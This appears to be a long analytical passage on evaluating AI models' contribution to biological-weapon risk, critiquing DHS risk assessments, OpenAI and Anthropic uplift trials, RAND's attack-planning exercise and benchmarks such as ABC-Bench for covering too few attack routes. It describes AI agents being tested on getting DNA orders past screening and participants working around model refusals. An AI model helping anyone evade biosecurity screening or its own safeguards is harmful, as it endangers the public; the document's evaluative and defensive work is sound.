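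DHS answered that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities for attackers' choices had considered terrorists' aims and the harm they might expect to cause. This fairly answers the charge that the assessment ignored intelligent adversaries, but it doesn't solve the problem in the table. Analysts who estimated in 2006 that 70 per cent of attackers would choose route A were thinking of the defences in place that year. To judge a defence that did not exist yet, DHS would have had to ask them again, potentially for thousands of probabilities.

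The department's better argument against the proposed replacements was that both the decision tree and the optimisation model assume attackers know from the start which choices will do the most harm in the end. DHS thought this unrealistic, since the government's own models could not always predict it and terrorists would have nothing comparable. A realistic model would need data on what attackers *believe* each choice would achieve, which DHS did not have. DHS added that a terrorist group's objectives are complex and hard to turn into one quantity to maximise.

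The National Research Council had already described its optimisation model as very conservative, and considered it good management to plan for the worst attack. If attackers care about something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts. However, a cautious assumption can waste money. If 70 per cent of attackers would stay on route A, splitting the budget leaves attackers' average success at 0.285, compared with 0.155 if the whole budget were spent on route A.

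Real attackers are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that half of those who prefer route A notice that it is blocked and move to route B. Their average success is then

0.35 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.28

DHS's argument depends on attackers knowing little about their options, and an AI system might change that. Like the advice in the previous section's example, information about which routes were still open would raise the figure from 0.28 towards 0.40 without making either route easier.

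DHS also had support from a poll it commissioned of outside specialists in risk and decision analysis. The specialists it lists include Vicki Bier, and the committee had itself cited her work on choosing what to protect from an unknown attacker. DHS concluded that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at worst a matter of scientific debate. It also pointed to a simpler analysis of the agents against several criteria, which had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities from the event tree. That agreement supports the ranking under the defences of the time, but it is not evidence about what attackers would do after those defences changed.

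### Later editions and audits

DHS (2008) publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions. The 2008 edition added indirect economic effects and harm to the environment and agriculture. It still reported relative risk, which DHS said the White House wanted. The department postponed work on decision-based models until the following financial year.

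DHS also planned to add more agents, including engineered and emerging ones. The National Research Council instead recommended less detail and suggested grouping agents into broader categories. It pointed out that a strict ranking would not reveal one inexpensive measure that worked against several agents outside the top tier. Grouping also makes it easier to account for substitution. A defence against a whole category leaves an attacker with fewer alternatives than a defence against a single agent, and a list of separate agents doesn't show that difference.

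The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, later examined how DHS worked with other departments on these assessments. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) lists biological assessments in 2006, 2008 and 2010, chemical ones in 2008 and 2010, and integrated ones in 2008 and 2011 that combined different kinds of weapon. DHS had also set up a working group of intelligence experts to review the threat data. As GAO describes them, the assessments still based the likelihood of an attack on a judgment of what an adversary was likely to do. GAO reports no improvement in how attackers' choices were modeled to reach that judgment, though there may have been one. The integrated assessments did compare biological and chemical weapons. But to represent a group like Aum Shinrikyo, an assessment would have to raise the probability of a chemical attack when biological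 attacks became harder.

DHS had been updating the assessments every two years and told GAO it would switch to every four. If experts revise their probabilities only for a new edition, the longer interval gives attackers more time to change plans before the next revision.

Another audit, GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), examined whether the results were used. It found that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments. These had directly informed 2 of the 12 response plans GAO examined, and officials for another two plans said they had not known the assessments existed. GAO recommended written guidance on when to use the assessments, and DHS agreed but never produced it.

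By April 2016 the department was working on a different tool. Officials told GAO that they had identified 102 programmes that had some influence on the risk of terrorism with these weapons, and were estimating how much risk each could "buy down", or reduce. They hoped to use the cumulative reduction to choose the best combination of programmes. In the two-route example, spending the whole budget on route A reduces risk by 0.315 if attackers keep to their old choices, but by only 0.10 if they respond. Adding up figures like 0.315 would count attacks that had only moved to another route as prevented.

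## Tests that score each stage separately

DHS tried to give each agent and route its own branch in an event tree. Tests of AI models are much smaller, and most score a model, or people using one, on a single stage or kind of skill. Assessors then have to judge what the scores mean for routes the tests did not cover.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

For its January 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with GPT-4 had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

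Outside experts, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 made people faster or the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

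The study could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. After correcting for all 50 at the usual 5 per cent level, each would need a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference exceeded one standard deviation. OpenAI pointed out that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

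OpenAI's main conclusion was that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) cautioned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the results may not fully support this conclusion.

Gryphon Scientific based each task's rubric on a "gold-standard" performance. An answer that missed a preliminary step earned no accuracy marks for the more advanced steps. This makes sense for a single route, because a failure at the start would ruin the later steps. But a participant could have lost marks for leaving out a step that their chosen route did not need.

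Only the innovation score could have recorded such a choice, since it included credit for solutions that the other two rubrics did not cover. Scores were low in every group, with or without GPT-4. OpenAI suggested that participants may have kept to techniques they knew would work because the exercise did not require new ones. That seems likely, since they were answering a specific request and spent 20 to 30 minutes on it. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could have suggested a substitute. Innovation is also an imperfect measure, since a useful substitute need not be new.

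### The question sets that followed

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific also built a set of long-form questions that a model answers in writing without a human participant. Such a test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anterola and colleagues describe the long-form questions as partly saturated for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and as saturated at all five stages for GPT-5, released in August 2025. They list no result for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

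OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable released model, also omits the long-form set from its current tests. OpenAI now uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached High, the lower of its two danger levels. Some of them concern tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice or from colleagues and rarely write down.

| Test | Questions | What it tests | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
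|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | Diagnosing problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | Correcting errors inserted into published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Multiple-choice questions across all five stages | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

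The thresholds come from the performance of human experts. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on the model's ability, and on that basis Astra passed three of the four.

Only the 60-question set, also developed with Gryphon Scientific, spans OpenAI's five stages. OpenAI says the questions focus on points where needing tacit knowledge or troubleshooting would delay an attacker. It doesn't disclose scores by stage, how many questions each stage has, how many agents the questions involve, or whether any two questions at the same stage concern different routes. Outsiders can therefore tell that the 2024 study had one agent and one process per stage, but they can't determine either number for the test in use today.

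A total score doesn't show how a model did at each stage. Astra's 63.3 per cent is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. If each of the five stages had 12 questions, a model could reach that total by answering 38 of 48 correctly across four stages and none at the fifth. The adjusted score of 90 per cent adds the equivalent of 16 questions on which Astra refused or gave only a partial, safe answer. Without scores by stage, it's unclear whether those 16 were spread evenly or came mostly from one stage.

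OpenAI's way of choosing questions may also bias the set towards difficult routes, because a route with more points where beginners get stuck supplies more possible questions. Specialists who looked for the hardest points at each stage could write 60 excellent questions and include hardly any about the route that a novice would find most practical. They may have corrected for this, but OpenAI's description doesn't show that they did.

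OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the questions, since doing so would create an information hazard and let future models train on the answers. However, a table with the number of agents and routes at each stage, identified only by letters, would seem to reveal very little. It would show whether the 12 or so questions at a stage tested one route or several.

OpenAI now believes that the 60-question set and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. Anterola and colleagues still listed TroubleshootingBench as unsaturated in July 2026. OpenAI's view of TroubleshootingBench is puzzling, because even Astra's adjusted score on it is only 63.5 per cent. One possible explanation is that the highest achievable score is well below 100 per cent, as it would be if some questions had debatable answers. If OpenAI retires both sets without replacing them, the two remaining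 tests for the High level will be organised by skill, not by stage.

### ABC-Bench

Question sets measure what a model knows, but an AI agent can also write and run code, search the web and operate laboratory software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents, developed mainly at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. The paper proposes seven design principles. Benchmarks should measure abilities that could help an attacker, test AI systems as agents with suitable tools, and together sample a diverse range of abilities. Scoring should be objective and fast enough to use on many models, and benchmarks should include a precisely described human baseline.

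The remaining principle is that a benchmark's tasks should together assess a "risk chain", with each task corresponding to one step in a pathway to harm. Assessors could then use the results to estimate whether an AI agent could complete the whole pathway. This would avoid the problem with OpenAI's 2024 study, whose five tasks did not belong to any one pathway.

ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a customer could order and join together, getting such fragments past the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot to join them. Eight AI models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, between 9 and 13 biologists with programming experience completed each task without AI in up to five hours. Each score is the average share of the available marks earned.

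| Task | Experts | AI agents | Missing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | None, but three models refused at least half the time |
| Getting past screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | Four models refused at least 90 per cent of the time |
| Robot code | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

The gap between experts and AI agents probably overstates the difference in biological ability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they framed every task as a coding problem, while a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool. But the simulated robot task may understate what the models can do. When a human assistant ran code from one older model on a real robot and passed back any error messages, all three attempts joined the DNA correctly.

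The three tasks are part of a single pathway. Liu and colleagues describe them as steps towards acquiring a hazardous DNA sequence and note that other steps are missing. All three would fall largely within the acquisition stage of OpenAI's scheme. The fragment and robot tasks specify the same method of joining DNA, so an AI agent can't earn marks by proposing a different one. Variants of a task, which change details such as the DNA sequence, test whether a result holds for other targets, but not whether it holds for other routes.

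Two of the principles are in some tension, because with a fixed number of tasks an assessor can either follow one pathway closely or sample several thinly. Liu and colleagues partly resolve this by asking for diversity *across* benchmarks, so that other groups would cover other pathways. That could work if someone kept track of which pathways the benchmarks covered, but a developer that ran only ABC-Bench would have results for only one pathway.

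Even for that one pathway, the scores do not yet estimate the chance of success. The AI agents earned partial credit for each criterion they met. An average of 0.78 could mean that 78 per cent of attempts succeeded completely, or that every attempt met most of the criteria but none met them all, in which case the chance of completing the step would be zero. The formula for multiplying stages requires the share of attempts that succeeded completely. It also requires each task to start from the previous task's results, but the robot task supplies its own DNA fragments.

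Refusals also leave gaps in the results. The four models without usable results on screening include three of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the least is known about the task with the most obvious potential for misuse. Developers can avoid this by giving testers a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested Astra on a more advanced screening task. One response on that task received full marks on both criteria, but SecureBio's experts still doubted that it would be efficient and reliable in practice.

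The present task scores how well an AI agent carries out one prescribed technical way past the controls around DNA orders. Liu and colleagues want a future version to test whether the agent can find gaps in the whole system of controls. The agent would then be free to look for an easier way, which is much closer to the choice a real attacker would face.

### Stages without a test

Anterola and colleagues reviewed seven possible indicators of biological risk and assigned each to stages in their own six-stage chain.

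| Indicator | Stages | Saturated in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Ideation | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Ideation to enhancement | Nearly |
| Virology troubleshooting | Enhancement | No |
| Modelling of biological sequences | Enhancement | No |
| TroubleshootingBench | Enhancement and formulation | No |
| OpenAI's tests of AI agents with biological tools | Acquisition | Unknown |
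| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Ideation to delivery | Not a benchmark |

Anterola and colleagues found no instrument specific to delivery. Only Anthropic's trials, in which people write plans for a whole project, cover it. None of the seven instruments on the paper's list is assigned to evasion either, though ABC-Bench's screening task, which is not listed, would partly fill that gap.

Acquisition is covered only slightly better, by one dedicated indicator whose method OpenAI has not published. Yet in Anterola and colleagues' model, these are the two stages with substitutable routes, where a result on one route is least informative about the others. Five of the seven indicators cover enhancement, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a chokepoint.

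Assigning tests to stages takes some judgment. Anterola and colleagues place the long-form questions at ideation in their list of indicators, but describe the same questions as covering all five stages in their history of scores. Both descriptions can be right. A written question about releasing an agent is about delivery, but it tests whether a model can supply information, which is the kind of help they associate with planning. OpenAI's sets therefore have some coverage of delivery if tests are sorted by subject, but not if they are sorted by the obstacle an attacker has to overcome.

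### What good and poor scores can support

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research institute Epoch AI. They found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common public benchmarks were largely saturated by June 2025. The exception was the virology troubleshooting test, on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

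For most of the unpublished tests, the companies gave too little detail for outsiders to check the results. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and one danger threshold was five times that baseline, or 125 per cent. Anthropic did not explain what range of scores was possible. Ho and Berg point out that stating the range would hardly have helped an attacker.

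Ho and Berg regarded a poor score on the public benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but a good score as highly ambiguous, because question sets leave out hands-on skill, access to a laboratory and much else that could stop a real project. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic had been largely right to adopt stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

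Their view of good scores still seems right. It is less safe to be reassured by a poor score, because that assumes an attacker would need the skill the benchmark measures. Ho and Berg themselves give a reason to doubt this for ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors that its designers inserted into published procedures. A real attacker could look up the correct procedure, so a model might do badly on such questions without hindering the attacker. ProtocolQA is the one High-level test on which Astra scored below the threshold.

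### General skills as a substitute for testing routes

OpenAI tests skills more than routes because it hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. If most routes depend on those skills, a broad test of them indirectly covers many routes, including some that nobody has thought to list. Assessors can also write such a test around harmless experiments, so it is less of an information hazard than a catalogue of routes.

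ABC-Bench offers some support for this argument. Liu and colleagues use tasks like fragment design and robot code to illustrate a second chain, in which the attacker obtains the agent another way and then modifies it. A model good at those tasks would help with both chains. TroubleshootingBench is also broad, with 52 procedures from scientists in four areas of biology.

The objection is that an easier route may need less of the skill being tested. In the invented example below, troubleshooting skill is scored from 0 to 10. A novice has a skill of 2 alone and 5 with a model's help. The assessors test only route A, which needs 8, and find that the novice fails with or without the model. What they miss depends on how much skill route B needs.

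| Skill that route B needs | Novice alone | Novice with the model | What the test of route A misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | The stage was already easy, but the model adds nothing |
| 4 | Fails | Succeeds | All of the uplift |
| 7 | Fails | Fails | Nothing |

The objection therefore applies only to routes just beyond what the attacker could manage alone. How many real routes fit that description is an empirical question, and it can't be answered with a threshold set at expert level. OpenAI's thresholds measure whether a model matches people who could follow a difficult route, which may be far more ability than an easy route requires.

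The same example shows when the shared-skills argument works. If the model raised the novice's skill to 9, the novice would succeed by route A and by any other route that needed less of the same skill. A high score on a demanding test, unlike a low one, is therefore fairly good evidence about easier routes of the same kind, though test scores in general may not carry over to real laboratories.

All of this treats laboratory skill as one quantity, but scores from ABC-Bench give some reason to doubt that. Across its eight models, the correlation between scores for fragment design and robot code is about −0.15, although both tasks involve coding and the same method of joining DNA. This figure can't show that the skills are unrelated, because there were only eight models, several perfect scores and many refusals. Still, the models' order on one task was a poor predictor of their order on the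 other. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came second on fragment design and last on robot code.

Astra's results are also uneven. It beat the expert threshold for troubleshooting unpublished procedures but fell short of the one for published procedures, even though one might expect published procedures to be easier for a model trained on much of the internet. Different experts set the two thresholds, so differences between the experts may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, the two tests are meant to measure closely related skills, and assessors who ran only one would have reached the opposite conclusion from those who ran only the other.

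Routes can also differ in ways that have little to do with troubleshooting. Ho and Berg report that virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory. If two routes need the same skill but only one needs expensive equipment, a model that points out the difference gives help that a skills test would not measure.

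A developer could check the shared-skills argument without publishing anything sensitive. It could write questions about two routes through the same stage, give both sets to a range of models and report how closely the scores matched. A close match at several stages would justify testing one route and relying on that result for the others. No developer has reported such a comparison for the tests described here.

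A missed route currently makes little difference to whether OpenAI classifies a model as High. OpenAI already treated all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High, and it treats Astra the same way. Evidence of an easier route could not move them out of that category. A missed route would matter more if a developer's model had scored below the thresholds and the developer took that as a reason to release it with weaker safeguards.

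It also matters for OpenAI's upper level, Critical, where the conclusion rests on poor scores. Astra fell below the threshold on all four current tests, so OpenAI decided it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The company lists creative ideation and the design of new pathogens among the obstacles to reaching that level. All four tests concern biological design, and in each the model predicts how a given biological system will behave. None gives the model an aim and lets it choose the approach. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says it is working to "expand our assessment to cover additional risk pathways", but does not say which pathways or how many.

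## Human trials with a free choice of plan or a fixed task

The person who writes a test question has usually also chosen the route. Organisers of a trial with human participants can instead set an aim and let people choose the agent and route themselves. Only this kind of trial can measure the effect of advice about routes, but most trials restrict the choice because a fixed task is cheaper to run, safer and simpler to score.

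### RAND's attack-planning exercise

The published trial that gave participants the most freedom is also one of the oldest. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a 2023 exercise for the research organisation RAND in which teams of three, called cells, played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a complete plan. The organisers assigned each cell one of four scenarios, which set the group's aims, location, target population and resources. One scenario also restricted the class of agent. Within these limits, the cells chose the agent and the routes.

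The main comparison had twelve cells. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The viability score is the geometric mean of those two scores, so a plan that was strong on one and weak on the other scored poorly.

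| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only cells. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many cells to detect one of 0.22. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" range begins.

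The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023, but that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Twelve plans can't support the much broader conclusion, which Walsh quotes from the time of publication, that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The chatbots also had their safeguards on, and several cells with LLM A complained that it refused so many questions that they went back to searching the internet.

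Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view of newer models in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, but they rely on examples rather than a comparison between people with and without AI.

In the 2023 exercise, a cell's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. Three extra cells, all with a chatbot, worked on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew chatbots well but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score is probably a little too high, because the plan did not go through the final round of discussion, which had lowered the others' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton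 and colleagues attribute the cell's result mainly to careful reading of published research.

Some of the variation came from the freedom to choose. Cells disagreed about whether their aims were attainable, so some settled for lesser aims and planned quite different attacks. Mouton and colleagues call this variation unhelpful and suggest that future organisers give cells background information or initial planning concepts. That would make plans easier to compare and a chatbot's effect easier to detect, but the organisers would also be making some of the choices that an AI system might influence. Mouton and colleagues also warn that too narrow a focus leads to defences that work only against a limited set of threats. It is hard to get both precision and variety with 12 cells. A larger trial could let cells choose freely and treat their choices as one of the results.

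### Anthropic's uplift trials

In trials with a narrower aim, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards avoided the problem of refusals seen in the RAND exercise.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a tally covering seven AI developers, gives the size of each group as 8 to 10 people. It lists no trial for the other six developers, so it evidently does not count OpenAI's 2024 study. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps of "the acquisition pathway". The singular may be only a turn of phrase, but if it is accurate, the rubric covered one pathway even though participants could write any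 plan they liked. This would matter a good deal for acquisition, one of the two stages where Anterola and colleagues think one route can replace another.

Anthropic lists a separate virology uplift trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It reported an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, and treated 2 times as the level that would signal concern.

A result this close to the threshold is sensitive to how graders treat an unexpected route. In a hypothetical trial, the control group averages 25 marks out of 100 and ten people with AI each write a plan that deserves 52, so the uplift is 2.08. If one of the ten used a workable route B, but the rubric covers only route A and graders give that plan 22 marks, the AI group's average falls to 49 and the uplift to 1.96. Anthropic's graders may well have allowed for alternative routes. Even if they did, a small trial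 can't reliably distinguish an uplift of 1.97 from one of 2.

Anthropic's later system cards rely partly on comparisons between models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes from a set of tests, including some on chemical and biological weapons, that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, similarly states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons are a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive trials, but they carry over any gap in the earlier assessment. If the tests of the stronger model missed a particular route, a finding that the new model is no stronger overall is little evidence about whether it could help with that route.

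The most recent determination concerns Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reports that Anthropic used several human-run and automated evaluations and concluded that the model could not replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. An expert team has more routes open to it than a novice does, so a trial that fixes the route leaves out more of what the team might do. MCNAIR also notes how much the determination depends on human-intensive evaluations, and their cost limits how many routes anyone can examine before a release.

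### A laboratory trial with fixed goals

All of these exercises ended with a written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 153 novices on physical laboratory work over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

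Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The researchers set the goal of each task but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants had more freedom than most fixed tasks allow, but they could choose only the techniques within a workflow that somebody else had selected. The inventory probably narrowed their choice further, since they could hardly follow a method that needed something the laboratory did not stock. Hong and colleagues also tracked whether participants asked for the "correct" materials, which implies that the researchers had decided in advance which methods would count.

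The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical single task, statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The observed difference was one person. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). This gap was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

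Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian model after the trial. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, its estimated ratio was only 1.32, compared with the 2.9 obtained by treating them as stages and cubing 1.42, so an average for single tasks is a poor guide to a specific sequence.

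AI seemed to help more with getting started. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. Participants with AI also made their first requests for materials sooner, though they were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A trial with fixed tasks on a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with AI. That is about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect varied widely between tests. On a DNA design task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. On long-form virology questions, it was 0.534 with AI and 0.582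 without it, which was not a significant difference.

Testing only the DNA design task would have shown a nearly fivefold gain, while testing only the long-form questions would have shown none. The participants, models and comparison were broadly the same for both, so uplift depends heavily on the task. An attacker free to choose could favour the tasks the model helps with most.

### A trial with a fixed agent

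Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for producing one pathogen that the assessors had chosen. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The trial had no group that used only the internet.

A specialist marked each plan pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80 per cent of the score. The other 20 per cent depended on how far the plan had progressed through the sequence of stages. The experts who wrote the rubric left out several key indicators so that the rubric would not itself be an information hazard.

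The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Both medians were zero, because eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

Kimi K3 is a reasonable comparison for testing whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that anyone can already download, which is what Reflection AI wanted to know. The result is weak evidence that Beam adds nothing to that risk. But the company also concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, which doesn't follow. The trial had no internet-only group to provide a baseline for measuring uplift, and the median score of zero doesn't reflect the one plan that scored 56, which deserves more attention. One such plan in a group of ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about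 45 per cent.

The company acknowledges that the trial covers a single pathogen and may not generalise to other threat pathways. It chose a pathogen already described in the scientific literature to test help with a known pathway and to make the result convincing to as many readers as possible. That is a good reason to use a canonical pathway, but it may not be the pathway an attacker is most likely to choose.

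### Why free choice does not guarantee coverage

These trials differ widely in what they left to the participants.

| Trial | Choice of agent | Choice of route | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Free, but restricted in one scenario | Free | Internet only |
| Anthropic, acquisition | Not specified in the tally | Own plan, graded on key steps | Basic internet |
| Hong and colleagues | Fixed | Own methods, within set tasks and an inventory | Internet only |
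| Reflection AI | Fixed | Details open, within a set approach | Another AI model |

Participants who are free to choose any plan may still all choose the same one. Suppose that 5 per cent of people would pick route C. In a group of ten, the chance that nobody picks it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With four cells, it is 81 per cent. A trial would need 59 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing route C even once, and one attempt would be little evidence of how hard the route is.

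Participants also have reasons to stay with what they know. They have a deadline, and graders may find a familiar plan easier to credit. If everyone in a group asks the same model, its advice may lead them all to the same route. This convergence would be worth measuring, because a real attacker might get the same advice. But the trial would then provide good evidence about the route the model recommends and hardly any about the others.

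Participants who are free to choose a route can still lose points if the rubric was written for a different one. For example, a rubric might have 14 equally weighted indicators written for route A and use Reflection AI's split of 80 points for indicators met and 20 for progress through the sequence. A complete plan by route A would score 100. Route B works just as well but doesn't need four of the steps, including the third. A complete plan by route B would meet ten indicators, for 57 points, and its progress through the sequence would stop after two steps, for 3 more. A reader would conclude from its score of 60 that the plan had serious gaps. Graders could avoid this by marking a step as unnecessary for the chosen route, provided they knew the route well enough to be sure.

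The specialists in the RAND exercise instead judged whether each plan would work, whatever route it took. Mouton and colleagues report that the eight specialists mostly agreed from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly. That is some evidence that assessors can score freely chosen plans consistently without a checklist. However, readers can't tell from a single number why a plan failed, and Mouton and colleagues want to divide the scores more finely in future.

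Average scores are also a poor guide to the strongest plan, which matters because one workable plan could be enough for an attack. In the RAND exercise, the cells with LLM A averaged almost the same as the internet-only cells (3.64 against 3.52), but their scores ranged from 2.37 to 5.11, compared with 2.99 to 4.32. The best of the 12 main plans came from a cell with a chatbot. This is not evidence that the chatbot helped, because eight of the 12 cells had one, so the best plan would come from one of them two times in three by chance alone.

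The number of plans above a fixed standard would be a more useful measure. The RAND result is still reassuring by that measure, because none of the plans was satisfactory. But even if 31 per cent of chatbot-assisted plans were good enough, a sample of eight would contain no good plans about 5 per cent of the time.

### Whether AI changed what people chose

None of these trials appears to have a published comparison of the options that people chose with and without AI. The closest thing is a remark from the RAND cell that had LLM A in scenario 2, which told the organisers after the exercise that the chatbot had helped it find an agent. Mouton and colleagues played this down because the same information was widely available online, including in an encyclopaedia and on public health websites.

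Their objection shows that the chatbot revealed nothing secret, but a model can change someone's choice without revealing a secret, as in the earlier example of advice about routes. Finding out whether that happened would require knowing what the cell had already been considering and what it would have found by searching.

The same cell wrote the plan that scored 5.11. It completed the acquisition stage in a different way that avoided some of the harder biological work, which left more time for the operational side. Its plan scored 1.5 points higher than that of the internet-only cell in the same scenario for operational feasibility, and only 0.25 lower for biological feasibility. Changing the route at one stage can therefore free effort for another, and a test that scored only acquisition would not have measured this benefit.

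These results do not show that AI was the cause. Mouton and colleagues do not attribute the change of route to the chatbot, and they found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that LLM A explained the better operational scores of the cells that had it. There was only one internet-only cell for comparison. The extra cell with the highest score of all did not rely on its chatbot for the central tactics of its plan.

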